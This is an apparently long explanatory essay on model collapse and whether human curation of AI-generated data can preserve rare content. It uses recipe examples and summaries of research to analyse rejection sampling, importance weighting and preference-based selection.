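# Can human curation of AI-generated data prevent model collapse?

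## How training on generated data loses rare content, and the case for human review

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when developers train generative models on the outputs of earlier models. It usually begins with the loss of rare content, such as unusual words and uncommon subjects. The outputs of each successive model then drift towards what was most typical in the original data. This is a practical problem because developers collect much of their training data from a web that now contains a great deal of generated text and images. They also generate training data on purpose. For example, Phi-3, a small language model, relies heavily on text from larger ones (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, 2026). The supply of human writing is also limited. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developers could exhaust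 high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032 (cited in Oxford Languages, *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data*, 2026).

A common reply to this worry is that people review generated content before anyone reuses it, and that their review keeps the data realistic. Whether it does depends on how review affects the dataset as a whole, rather than individual items.

### Distributions, tails and perplexity

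Here, a distribution is how often each kind of content occurs in a body of data or in a model's outputs. In a large collection of recipes, 30% might be for soups, 5% might be for pickles, and one in 1,000 might use acorn flour. The tail of the distribution is the content that occurs rarely, like the acorn-flour recipes. Taken together, the tail can be a large part of the collection. For example, 200 kinds of recipe that each account for one recipe in 1,000 make up a fifth of the total.

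A generative model is a program that approximates the distribution of its training data and produces new items by sampling from that approximation. Real data is data that people made or recorded from the world, rather than data that a model generated.

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how poorly a particular model predicts a text. The calculation averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next, then exponentiates the result. A model that guessed blindly among 20 equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20. Ordinary text has low perplexity, while rare or unusual text has high perplexity. Nonsense also has high perplexity, which makes some results below harder to interpret.

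Recursive training means training each new model partly or wholly on the outputs of earlier models. Each round consists of generating data, curating it and training the next model on it. Curation is any human or automated step that selects, ranks, corrects or adds to the generated data before training. Yarin Gal, one of the researchers who described model collapse, explains in *The Collapse of GPT* (Communications of the ACM) that collapse arises when there are many steps and each depends on the output of the one before. A hospital that adds synthetic scans to a small set of real cancer scans only once does not run this risk.

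### Why the tail goes first

The standard account of the mechanism is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which describes three sources of error that compound from round to round. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), LeBrun and colleagues had already found in 2021 that neural language models distort the distribution they learn from, and a 2023 preprint that first defined model collapse named two mechanisms behind it.

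The main one is finite sampling, which the paper calls statistical approximation error. Acorn-flour recipes make up 1 in 1,000, so a recipe drawn at random misses them with probability 0.999, and 1,000 draws all miss them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained only on a sample without them has no evidence that such recipes exist. If exactly one turns up, the model learns the correct share, but the 37% risk applies again when it generates 1,000 recipes for its successor. Sometimes two or three turn up and the share rises for a while, which gives some protection, but once the share reaches zero it stays there.

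Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) model this as a recursion in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. If a kind of content has share P in one round, its count among the next round's n samples follows a Binomial(n, P) distribution, and its new share is that count divided by n. For the acorn-flour recipes, which start with a share of 1 in 1,000, drawing 1,000 samples each round gives a probability of loss of about 37% after one round, 53% after two and 84% after ten. The expected share never changes, so random sampling isn't biased against rare content. Rare content disappears because shares fluctuate and content can't return once its share reaches zero. In the long run one kind of content takes over, and the probability that any given kind does so equals its original share. The acorn-flour recipes therefore have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the only recipes left and a 999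 in 1,000 chance of vanishing.

How long content survives depends on how many examples of it the original dataset contained. Suresh and colleagues prove that content with λ original examples is still present after k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). Something that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds, while the formula guarantees something that occurred once the same chance of lasting only one round. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time in these simple models, which is surely right for common content but much less reassuring for rare content. In a dataset of a billion documents, content found in 1 in 1,000 documents still has a million examples, so the content at risk from sampling is whatever occurs only a handful of times, and there is usually a great deal of it.

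Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity and would remain even with unlimited data. The *Nature* paper's example is fitting a single bell curve to data that form two separate humps. The best such curve peaks between the humps, so the model assigns high probability to values that rarely occur and too little to common ones. Functional approximation error is imperfect learning caused by the training procedure, for instance by systematic tendencies of the usual optimisation method or the choice of objective. It would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

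The way developers generate text from a trained model can also reduce rare content. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common decoding methods favour high-probability sequences instead of sampling faithfully from the learned distribution, so even a perfect model of the data would produce too much typical text. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) makes the same point about the "temperature" setting. Low values sharpen the distribution and remove rare events from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set. Unlike random sampling, this bias works consistently against rare content in every round.

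Shumailov and colleagues describe two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail. In late collapse, its distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variance. They prove that if each round fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Suresh and colleagues add that the shrinkage takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples per round, so with millions of samples, sampling error alone is unlikely to cause late collapse in practice. Early collapse is a more immediate risk and is harder to notice, because a model that has lost its rarest content still handles common requests well. In *What is model collapse?*, an IBM explainer, Gomstyn and Jonker (2024) illustrate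 early collapse with a recommendation system that keeps offering black and white shoes to a shopper who likes lime green ones.

### The experiments behind the warning

The language experiment in the *Nature* paper used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The researchers trained the model further on the real text, cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another in the same way, and continued for several rounds. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

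The researchers measured perplexity in two ways. They first tested the later models on real Wikipedia text, and perplexity rose from about 20 to 28, meaning that models trained on generated text predicted real text less well. The degradation was minor when they kept a random tenth of the original data in every round. They then used the first model, which was trained on real data, to score the text that later models generated. Most perplexities fell, because later models produced more and more text that the first model rated as likely. But a new, longer tail also appeared at the high end, made up of sequences that the first model would never have produced. The researchers interpret this tail as accumulated error rather than a recovery of rare content, and their sample outputs support that interpretation. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but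 recognisable account of Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models lost rare content from the real data while producing more unusual content that was not in it. Counting unusual outputs would not distinguish the two changes.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can establish. First, it generated text by beam search, which *ForTIFAI* lists among the decoding methods that favour likely sequences, so some of the drift towards low perplexity presumably comes from decoding and would be weaker under plain sampling. The researchers tested whether repetitive output was responsible by penalising repetition, but the resulting models did even worse, with perplexity about double the original. Second, in the main condition, generated text replaced the real text entirely. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large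 Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to later analyses, the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic settings. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that collapse has not yet happened to a deployed system.

The *Nature* paper warns specifically about "indiscriminate use of model-generated content in training", which it says "causes irreversible defects". In its experiment, every generated block went into the next training set without anyone reading it, so the result doesn't show what happens when people review the data. The setup may also be unrealistic. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, argue that users have already curated much of the synthetic data on the web, since people tend to post the outputs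 they like and discard the others. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly contrasts the closed loop of the training experiments with a social loop in which people or institutions decide whether each machine-made contribution persists.

Shumailov and colleagues called for preserving access to the original data and for a continuing supply of data not generated by language models, but they did not propose human review as the remedy. The IBM explainer's list of preventive measures also omits human review.

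### Three strengths of the claim

People who do recommend human review make claims of quite different strength, often within the same article.

The most modest claim for human review is that it removes bad outputs. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, writes that "to get quality, we still need humans". *Hands-On Tutorial* (2024), a guide to labelling data with the help of language models, calls a human in the loop "essential to ensure high-quality and accurate annotations". *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that both humans and machines find it easier to tell good examples from bad than to produce good ones, which is a reason to expect review to work. Reviewers make mistakes, but a competent reviewer who discards faulty items will leave fewer of them in the collection.

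Some sources make the stronger claim that review stops the degradation. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) state it most clearly in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, where they write that retraining on synthetic data "will not cause model collapse" if an external verifier, which may be a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each output by some test. Feng and colleagues end their introduction with "verification is all you need!" Others now treat the point as settled. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026), a paper on refining image datasets, cites earlier work as having shown that a verifier that assesses the quality of generations can avoid the destructive loop. Humans in the Loop, a company that sells annotation services and so has an interest in the answer, describes corrected data as "immunizing" a model against collapse in *What Is Model Collapse and Why It's a 2025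 Concern*.

The research supports a narrower claim than this. Yi and colleagues also say in their abstract that the early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. Feng and colleagues study synthetic answers to given questions. In their theoretical model those questions come from the real distribution, so much of the variety is already there before the verifier is applied.

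The strongest claim for human review is that it restores the distribution of real data, or at least keeps generated data close to it. Few sources state this outright, though many imply it. Feng and colleagues come close, saying that the ability to rank good labels above bad ones is all one needs "to re-attain model performance akin to training on clean original data", but a model could perform that well without its training data matching the real distribution. Humans in the Loop writes that human involvement keeps models "aligned with real-world complexities". Oxford Languages, the dictionary-data arm of Oxford University Press, says that human-curated "anchors" mixed with synthetic text "help maintain distribution stability over time"; it sells such data. A medical study by He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*,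 attributes the loss of rare findings to the absence of "mandatory human verification".

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) come closest to a theoretical case for human review in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*. They prove that recursive training becomes exponentially more stable if an idealised correction function changes each output into one that is more likely under the true distribution. The proof assumes that the corrector knows the true distribution, but it is doubtful that human reviewers do. In their experiments on synthetic human motion, the correction relied on expert knowledge, such as the laws of physics programmed into a simulator, and reviewers of essays or photographs have nothing comparable to consult.

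Some of the support for the strongest claim concerns data that people created rather than reviewed. The labelling-software company Label Studio reports that between 125 and 200 new data points made by people are enough to "substantially restore" a model degraded by fully synthetic training. This does not show that having people judge 200 synthetic data points would have the same effect. Oxford Languages uses "human-curated" for both content that experts created and content that they only reviewed, though the two may have very different effects on a distribution.

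### Quality and coverage

Much of the misunderstanding comes from confusing quality with coverage. Quality is whether a single output is correct, fluent or plausible, while coverage is whether a whole collection contains everything the real data contains, in realistic proportions.

Suppose the real data are 1,000 recipes: 600 for soups, 350 for breads, 49 for pickles and one that uses acorn flour. A model generates 1,000 new recipes, 640 for soups and 360 for breads. A professional cook tests them all and finds that every one works. The new collection has perfect quality but poor coverage, because it lacks two of the four kinds, which made up 5% of the real recipes. The cook has no reason to reject anything, since the missing kinds are not a defect in any individual recipe. A collection could just as well have perfect coverage but poor quality, with all four kinds in exactly the right numbers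 but the wrong oven temperature in every fifth recipe.

The modest claim about review concerns only quality, and the strongest concerns coverage. The claim that review stops degradation could concern either, depending on how degradation is measured. Removing wrong answers from the training data may well halt a decline in the share of correct answers, but that result would not settle whether rare content survives. Yi and colleagues may therefore be right that verification prevents collapse in the settings they study, but it would not follow that verified data remain representative.

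### What reviewers do

A reviewer is a person who curates data, which can involve several different activities. The simplest is to accept or reject each output, as a verifier does. Yi and colleagues analyse this form of review because, they say, yes-or-no answers are cheaper to collect and less noisy than more detailed judgements.

Reviewers may also choose a favourite from several outputs. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of the image generator Midjourney. A user types a request, the system offers four pictures, and the user asks for one in higher resolution. Only these higher-resolution pictures enter JourneyDB, a dataset of generated images, so users can curate the dataset without intending to or knowing that it exists. Theorists represent such choices with a reward, a number for how much a reviewer prefers an output. The higher a picture's reward relative to the other three, the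 more likely the user is to pick it.

Other reviewers change the content itself. They may correct a single error, such as a wrong date, or rewrite most of the output. They may also add material that no model produced, such as examples of rare cases that they wrote or collected themselves. Commercial services tend to combine these activities and limit how much of the output people review. Humans in the Loop advises clients to send an item to a person only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold such as 80%, or when the item looks very different from the training data. Reviewers then never see most of the typical, high-confidence output.

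Reviewers can supply missing content when they correct, rewrite or add to a model's outputs, but rejecting or selecting outputs can only change the proportions of what the model has already generated.

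## What accepting and rejecting outputs can and cannot change

A reviewer who keeps some of a model's outputs and discards the rest is doing rejection sampling, a standard statistical procedure. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace it to von Neumann in 1951. It involves drawing items from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some so that the rest follow a different distribution. How different that distribution can be depends on the original distribution and the rule for discarding.

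### The selection formula

Suppose that a model produces output x with probability p(x) and that the reviewer accepts it with probability a(x). The probability that the model produces x and the reviewer then keeps it is p(x)a(x). Adding up these products over all possible outputs gives Z, the overall acceptance rate. The kept data therefore follow the distribution

p(x)a(x)/Z.

*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formula in its work on image generators, but the formula is not specific to images.

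If p(x) is zero, the product is zero whatever the reviewer does. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticizes accept-or-reject methods in general on this ground, since the accepted samples can only come from the range of content that the generator has learned. Block and Polyanskiy consider selection rules that can depend in any way on a whole batch of outputs. If the model may be missing some part of the real distribution entirely, no such rule can bring the selected outputs arbitrarily close to the real data.

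Now suppose the reviewer judges only whether each output is valid. Then a(x) is the same for every valid output, so it cancels when we compare the probabilities of two valid outputs. If the model produces three valid soup recipes for every valid bread recipe, the kept data will have the same ratio. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent result in *The Invisible Leash* for an idealised form of training that rewards a model only for correct answers. The training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Even if the reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid outputs, the proportions don't change as long as the error rate is the same for every kind of valid output.

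But this neutrality applies only to the valid outputs, and models may well make more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a model generates 900 soup recipes, 10% of which don't work, and 100 pickle recipes, half of which don't work. A faultless reviewer keeps 810 soup recipes and 50 pickle recipes. Pickles fall from 10% of the generated recipes to 5.8% of the kept ones, even though the reviewer has no bias against them.

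To restore the real distribution, the reviewer needs a different rule. Write q(x) for the real frequency of x. The kept data match it only if p(x)a(x)/Z equals q(x), which means that acceptance must be proportional to q(x)/p(x), the real frequency divided by the model's frequency. Since no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, the most generous rule that works is

a(x) = q(x)/(M p(x)),

where M is the largest value of the ratio q(x)/p(x) for any kind of content. The overall acceptance rate is then 1/M, so the reviewer must look at M outputs for each one kept. If the model never produces some real content, M is infinite and the rule doesn't exist.

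### An example with three kinds of recipe

Suppose real recipes are 90% soups, 9% breads and 1% pickles, while a model produces 95%, 4.9% and 0.1%. Assume every generated recipe works. The ratio of real share to model share is largest for pickles, at 1% divided by 0.1%, so M is 10.

| Kind | Real share | Model's share | Restoring acceptance rate | Generated, of 10,000 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
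| Soups | 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 9,500 | 900 |
| Breads | 9% | 4.9% | 18.4% | 490 | 90 |
| Pickles | 1% | 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The 1,000 kept recipes have exactly the right proportions, but the reviewer has had to throw away 8,600 good soup recipes and 400 good bread recipes. Nothing in the recipes themselves could justify this, so checking whether each one works is not enough. The reviewer must know how common each kind is in reality and in the model's output, and must be willing to reject good recipes based on those proportions alone.

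The number of outputs the reviewer must examine also depends on the kind the model underproduces most. If the model produced pickles only once in 100,000 recipes, the reviewer would need to examine 1,000 outputs for each one kept. Verine and colleagues therefore work out the best rule for a reviewer who can examine only K outputs per item kept. The rule takes the acceptance rates that would restore the real shares, scales them all up by a common factor and caps them at 100%. With K = 2 in the recipe example, the reviewer accepts about 48% of soups, 93% of breads and all pickles. The kept collection is then 90.7% soups, 9.1% breads and 0.2% pickles, which brings breads back to roughly their real share but pickles to only a fifth of theirs.

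No other rule could raise the pickles' share more on that budget. Verine and colleagues also prove that examining K outputs per kept item can raise the share of any kind at most K-fold. A similar limit applies when people pick a favourite. Ferbach and colleagues show that choosing one of K outputs multiplies each output's probability by a factor between zero and K. Even if a Midjourney user choosing among four pictures always prefers a rare kind, its share will therefore not quite quadruple.

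A reviewer can also make the rare kind rarer. Suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of soups and breads but only 40% of pickles, perhaps because pickle recipes look odd. In one round, the share of pickles falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is a twentieth of the real share. A stricter reviewer who accepts 20% of soups and breads and 10% of pickles causes the same drop, because only the ratio of the acceptance rates matters. The same habit in later rounds would compound the loss.

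### Where the real frequencies come from

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) reviewed an image generator's output with a discriminator, a program trained to tell real images from generated ones. If an ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of both, gives an image a 75% probability of being real, then images like it are three times as frequent in the real data as in the model's output, because 0.75/0.25 is 3. The restoring rule requires this ratio.

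The discriminator can supply it only because its training included real data. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) likewise obtains its ratios by comparing a biased dataset with a separate reference dataset. A person who sees only generated outputs can compare them only with memory and general knowledge. Published statistics can help with some properties, such as patients' ages, but nobody publishes the real frequency of every subject, style and turn of phrase. Methods that estimate proportions over a whole collection can fill part of this gap, but they too need some information about the real data.

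Weighting the outputs can also correct the proportions without discarding anything. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) gives each output a weight equal to its estimated ratio. In the recipe example, each soup would count as 0.95 of a recipe, each bread as 1.84 and each pickle as 10, which makes the weighted shares 90%, 9% and 1%. But only ten of 10,000 generated recipes would be for pickles, and counting each of them ten times adds no variety.

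Weighting also requires many more samples when the model and reality differ in many ways at once. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate estimates require roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over real items of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x). In the recipe example D is only about 0.03, so weighting needs few extra samples to estimate overall averages. But if a long text involves 500 independent choices, each as distorted as the choice between soups, breads and pickles, the divergences add up to about 14.5, and the required number of texts rises to about two million.

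Even with good estimates, selection may bring the outputs closer to the real data overall without improving coverage. Verine and colleagues applied their rule to a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, trained on a standard set of small photographs. When they kept only a quarter of its images, a standard measure of distance from the real collection fell by about 20%, from 1.97 to 1.57. Recall, which measures how much of the real data's range the generated images cover, rose only from 86.6% to 86.7%.

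In the same paper, recall did rise when the researchers trained the generator itself further, taking the later rejection step into account. This training favored more varied outputs and relied on the filter to remove mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, recall after rejection rose from 34% to 46%, while precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, fell from 27.8% to 26.8%. This suggests that selection is more useful when the model produces a wide range of outputs, including some flawed ones, than when its outputs are polished but less varied.

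Selection can do more when the pool already contains human work, because it can then favour content that did not come from a model. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained small language models for several rounds on mixtures of human and generated text, without labels to distinguish them. They used a detector to estimate how likely each text was to be machine-made, then sampled the next training set with weights that favoured texts that were probably human. This prevented the decline that occurred when they trained on the whole pool. When the pool was half human, the models did slightly better than models trained on the human texts alone.

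This is a success for selection, but it does not show that selecting among generated texts alone would have worked, because the human half of the pool still contained the tail. More data is also not necessarily better when its source is unknown. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analyse the simple task of estimating an average when every round after the first is purely synthetic. Pooling all the rounds with equal weight eventually gives an error variance about 1.64 times that of using only the original real data.

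### Which defects selection removes

Whether selection can remove a defect depends largely on what a reviewer would have to look at in order to see it.

| Defect | What reveals it | What selection can do |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, garbled text, visible artefacts | The item itself | Remove the items that reviewers recognise as faulty |
| Duplicates | Other items in the collection | Remove the extra copies |
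| Wrong proportions of valid items | Real frequencies | Nothing, unless the reviewer rejects good items to meet a target |
| Absent content | Real data, or knowledge of what ought to be there | Nothing |

Review works well against defects in individual items, even when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 90% of these while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones. Only about 1.2% of the kept items would be faulty. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, a ninth-generation model produced a passage about jackrabbits that such a reviewer would reject. Review could therefore remove much of the new, nonsensical tail that recursive training creates, but it would not restore the original tail.

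The way a model generates text partly determines how much of the damage takes this visible form. Drayson and colleagues compared several decoding methods. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chose each token from the 50 most probable, its outputs drifted towards low perplexity and became more alike. When it sampled from the full distribution, they drifted the other way, into long, incoherent text. A reviewer could reject most of the incoherent text but would find much less to object to in the narrower text. But SmolLM2, a newer small model, hardly deteriorated under full sampling. Its perplexity on real text rose only from 13.4 to 14.8 over nine rounds.

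Duplicates are harder to catch because each copy may be good on its own. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers Valparaíso, Chile, when asked to name a random city. The repetition is visible only when someone compares several answers, so a reviewer must consider what the collection already contains as well as the item itself. Deleting the extra copies leaves a smaller dataset with one Valparaíso, but it doesn't add any other cities.

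A collection without duplicates can still have the wrong proportions. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 short patient cases covering 18 medical conditions in the United States. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs the researchers compared were near-duplicates. Yet the racial proportions differed significantly from published figures for all 18 conditions. In the median condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. Patients of every race have these conditions, so the skewed proportions don't make any single case wrong.

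The same problem arises with sex and age. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 901 of the 1,000 heart-failure patients that GPT-4 generated were male, against about half in reality. Removing enough of the men would correct this, but would also discard about 800 sound cases. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared generated patients with the UK census and found that people under 25 were virtually absent. Reviewers would have almost no young patients to select, and may never notice their absence while reading about one middle-aged patient after another.

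### Could the model still contain the missing content?

Defenders of review can make a good case that a single batch doesn't show everything the model can produce. Content missing from the batch may still have a low but nonzero probability, in which case the curator can generate far more outputs, or ask for the rare content directly, and have reviewers pick out the good examples.

Wu and colleagues point out that a typical language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero unless its operators block the token. Failing to find an output is also weak evidence that the model can't produce it. If 8,192 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 at the usual 95% confidence level. In the recipe example, where the model produces pickles once in 1,000 recipes, about 3,000 recipes would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one pickle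 recipe.

Experiments confirm that models can often produce more valid answers than their first attempts show. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) had Llama 8B and GPT-4o generate many answers to simple questions that have several valid ones. A single answer covered 6% of the valid answers on average, while up to 1,000 answers covered between 91% and 98%, depending on the model and prompt. With one prompt, increasing the number of answers from 100 to 1,000 raised Llama 8B's coverage only from 92.4% to 96.5%, recovering about half of the valid answers that were still missing.

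Targeted prompts can find rare outputs more efficiently than ordinary sampling. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined models that had become less varied after training on arithmetic problems with automatically checked answers. The training had mainly made the models less likely to start alternative solutions, with the largest single drop at the first number, but had not damaged their ability to complete them. A prompt that supplies the opening step might therefore recover solutions that ordinary sampling almost never reaches. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) generated text aimed at each item on a list of safety-related patterns inside a model and covered 99.74% of the list. Natural sampling on the same budget increased coverage only gradually, especially for the rarest patterns.

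Heavy sampling is less effective when valid rare outputs are no more probable than nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied this problem in 14 language models. At each step, the models gave most of the probability to a few valid tokens and the rest to a long tail of mixed valid and invalid tokens. Raising the temperature makes rare valid tokens more likely, but much of the extra probability goes to invalid ones. Cutting off the tail removes both. The researchers prove that if enough steps have this problem, any cutoff that keeps nearly all outputs valid also excludes valid texts, and the share of valid texts that remains shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. Larger models were only modestly better.

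Reviewers can help here because they are good at telling valid outputs from invalid ones. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled only from tokens that a separate model had judged valid, for just the first two steps, the texts were more varied than under any standard cut-off. But that procedure steers the text while it is being generated. A person who reviews finished texts has to read through the nonsense to find the rare valid ones, and the amount of nonsense grows with the length of the text. The mathematical guarantee of a non-zero probability is little practical help, because it applies to every possible string of tokens, including those that will almost certainly never be generated.

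Targeted prompting avoids much of this reading, but someone must know what to ask for. *Qwen-Scope* could come close to complete coverage because it had a list of what to cover. A curator who has never heard of acorn flour won't request recipes for it. One who has noticed that they are missing can request 50, but must still decide how many to include, which again requires knowing the real frequencies. The 50 recipes will also be the model's approximations. If its training data contained only two acorn-flour recipes, most of the new ones will probably be variations on those two or guesses based on recipes for other kinds of flour, and a reviewer can choose only among these.

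## What happens when people repeatedly keep the outputs they prefer

Midjourney users have curated the JourneyDB dataset on a large scale by enlarging their favourite of four pictures. In *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) published 4,692,751 images from Midjourney's public Discord channel, each paired with its prompt. They intended the dataset for testing how well models understand generated images, but anyone can download it and train an image generator on it.

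Users choose the pictures they like most, even when all four are free of mistakes. A check for validity alone leaves the relative proportions of valid outputs unchanged, but preference favours some valid outputs over others, and it may favour the same ones every time. Software can also choose on people's behalf. For example, LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of images from the web, contains generated pictures selected by a program that learned from human ratings.

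### A model of choosing favourites

Ferbach and colleagues represent this kind of curation as a loop. The current model generates K candidates at random and a person keeps one of them. This repeats until there is enough data to train the next model, which learns only from what people kept. The person keeps candidate x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)),

where r(x) is the reward of output x. This is Luce's choice rule, a standard model of human decisions. It allows people to be inconsistent. If one picture has an e^r of 2 and another has an e^r of 1, the person picks the first two times out of three. Only the ratio matters, so values of 20 and 10 would give the same result.

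Assume that the next model learns the distribution of the kept outputs exactly. Its distribution is then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) H(x), where H(x) = E[K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_{K−1}))],

and the expectation is over K − 1 rivals drawn from the current model. H(x) is K times the chance that x beats those rivals. If everything is equally likeable, each candidate wins one time in K, so H is 1 and nothing changes. Outputs that win more often than that gain share, and the others lose it. This is the selection formula again, except that the acceptance rate now depends on the competition, so the same picture does worse as its rivals improve.

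When K is large, the rivals' average hardly varies from one draw to the next, and the update approaches

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs.

Suppose a model writes soup and bread recipes equally often, and e^r is twice as high for bread as for soup. If people choose between two recipes at a time, a quarter of the pairs are both bread and half are mixed, and people choose bread in two-thirds of the mixed pairs. Bread's share of the kept recipes is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 58.3%. As the number of recipes in each choice (K) grows, bread's share approaches 66.7%.

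| Bread's share | Choosing between two | Choosing among four | Large-K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 58.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| After 5 rounds | 85.6% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| After 10 rounds | 97.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

As the number of candidates, K, becomes very large, the odds approach doubling every round, which would bring them to 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds. Offering people fewer candidates slows the process without changing its direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that less-liked outputs lose ground to better-liked ones whenever K is at least two, and that the guaranteed minimum loss per round grows with K. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with between 16 and 1,024 candidates.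 Results for 256 and 1,024 candidates were almost the same, while diversity fell more gradually with 16 or 32. People don't compare 256 pictures by eye, so human curation probably reduces diversity at the slower rates seen with fewer candidates.

Even at its slowest, preference removes content quickly compared with random sampling. Sampling mainly affects content with few examples, and content with a million examples has a good chance of lasting a million rounds. But suppose people choosing among four candidates like that content half as much as everything else. Its share would fall by about 43% per round, and after 25 rounds only about one of the million examples would be left. Starting with a billion examples would add only 12 rounds, so a large dataset gives very little protection to content that people like less.

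Curation changes the outputs more slowly when preferences are weak. If people choose bread over soup 51% of the time, bread's share is only about 60% after ten rounds in the large-K limit.

### Why the outputs end up equally liked

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where Var[e^r] is the variance of e^r among the current model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that the initial model can reach. The average rises because better-liked outputs win more than their share of the choices. The rise depends on the variance because people can only favour some outputs over others if the outputs differ in appeal. If all the candidates are equally likeable, the choice is random and the average stays where it is.

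The average can't exceed e^(r*), so the gains over all rounds must add up to a finite total. Each gain is at least a fixed multiple of that round's variance, so the variances also have a finite total and must shrink to zero. The outputs therefore end up equally liked. Their reward approaches the maximum, rather than some lower level, because the share of outputs within any given distance of the maximum never falls.

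Over many rounds, the distribution of outputs approaches the initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs and rescaled to add up to 100%. H(x) depends on an output only through its reward, so the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward change by the same factor. If leek soups and onion soups tie for the highest reward and leek soups are three times as common at the start, they will be three times as common in the limit. The proof requires the initial model to give the highest-reward outputs positive probability. If the best output is instead a single point on a continuous scale, the outputs concentrate ever closer to it.

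How much variety survives therefore depends on how many outputs tie for first place. If people care only about whether a recipe works, all the working recipes tie and keep their original proportions. Very few recipes tie when people have an opinion about every ingredient, so almost all the variety is lost. Ferbach and colleagues ran a simulation that started with points in eight clusters. They gave the same top reward to every point within a radius of one from the centre of one cluster, to stop everything collapsing to a single point. Beyond that radius, the reward fell with distance. After five rounds of pairwise choices, the points had concentrated in that cluster.

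The same reasoning implies that human review can make data less realistic. Ferbach and colleagues prove that curation leaves a distribution unchanged only if all its outputs have the same reward, which is surely not true of real data. Suppose a model reproduces the real distribution of recipes perfectly, with 90% soups, 9% breads and 1% pickles, and breads have twice the e^r of soups and pickles. One round of curation in the large-K limit changes the shares to 82.6% soups, 16.5% breads and 0.9% pickles. After ten rounds, 99% of the recipes are for bread.

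Bread started as a fairly uncommon kind, so preference doesn't always work against rare content. A rare kind that people love can take over a curated collection, whereas random loss doesn't depend on what people like. But only the best-liked part of the tail survives curation, and the loss is worse if people tend to prefer what is typical.

### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

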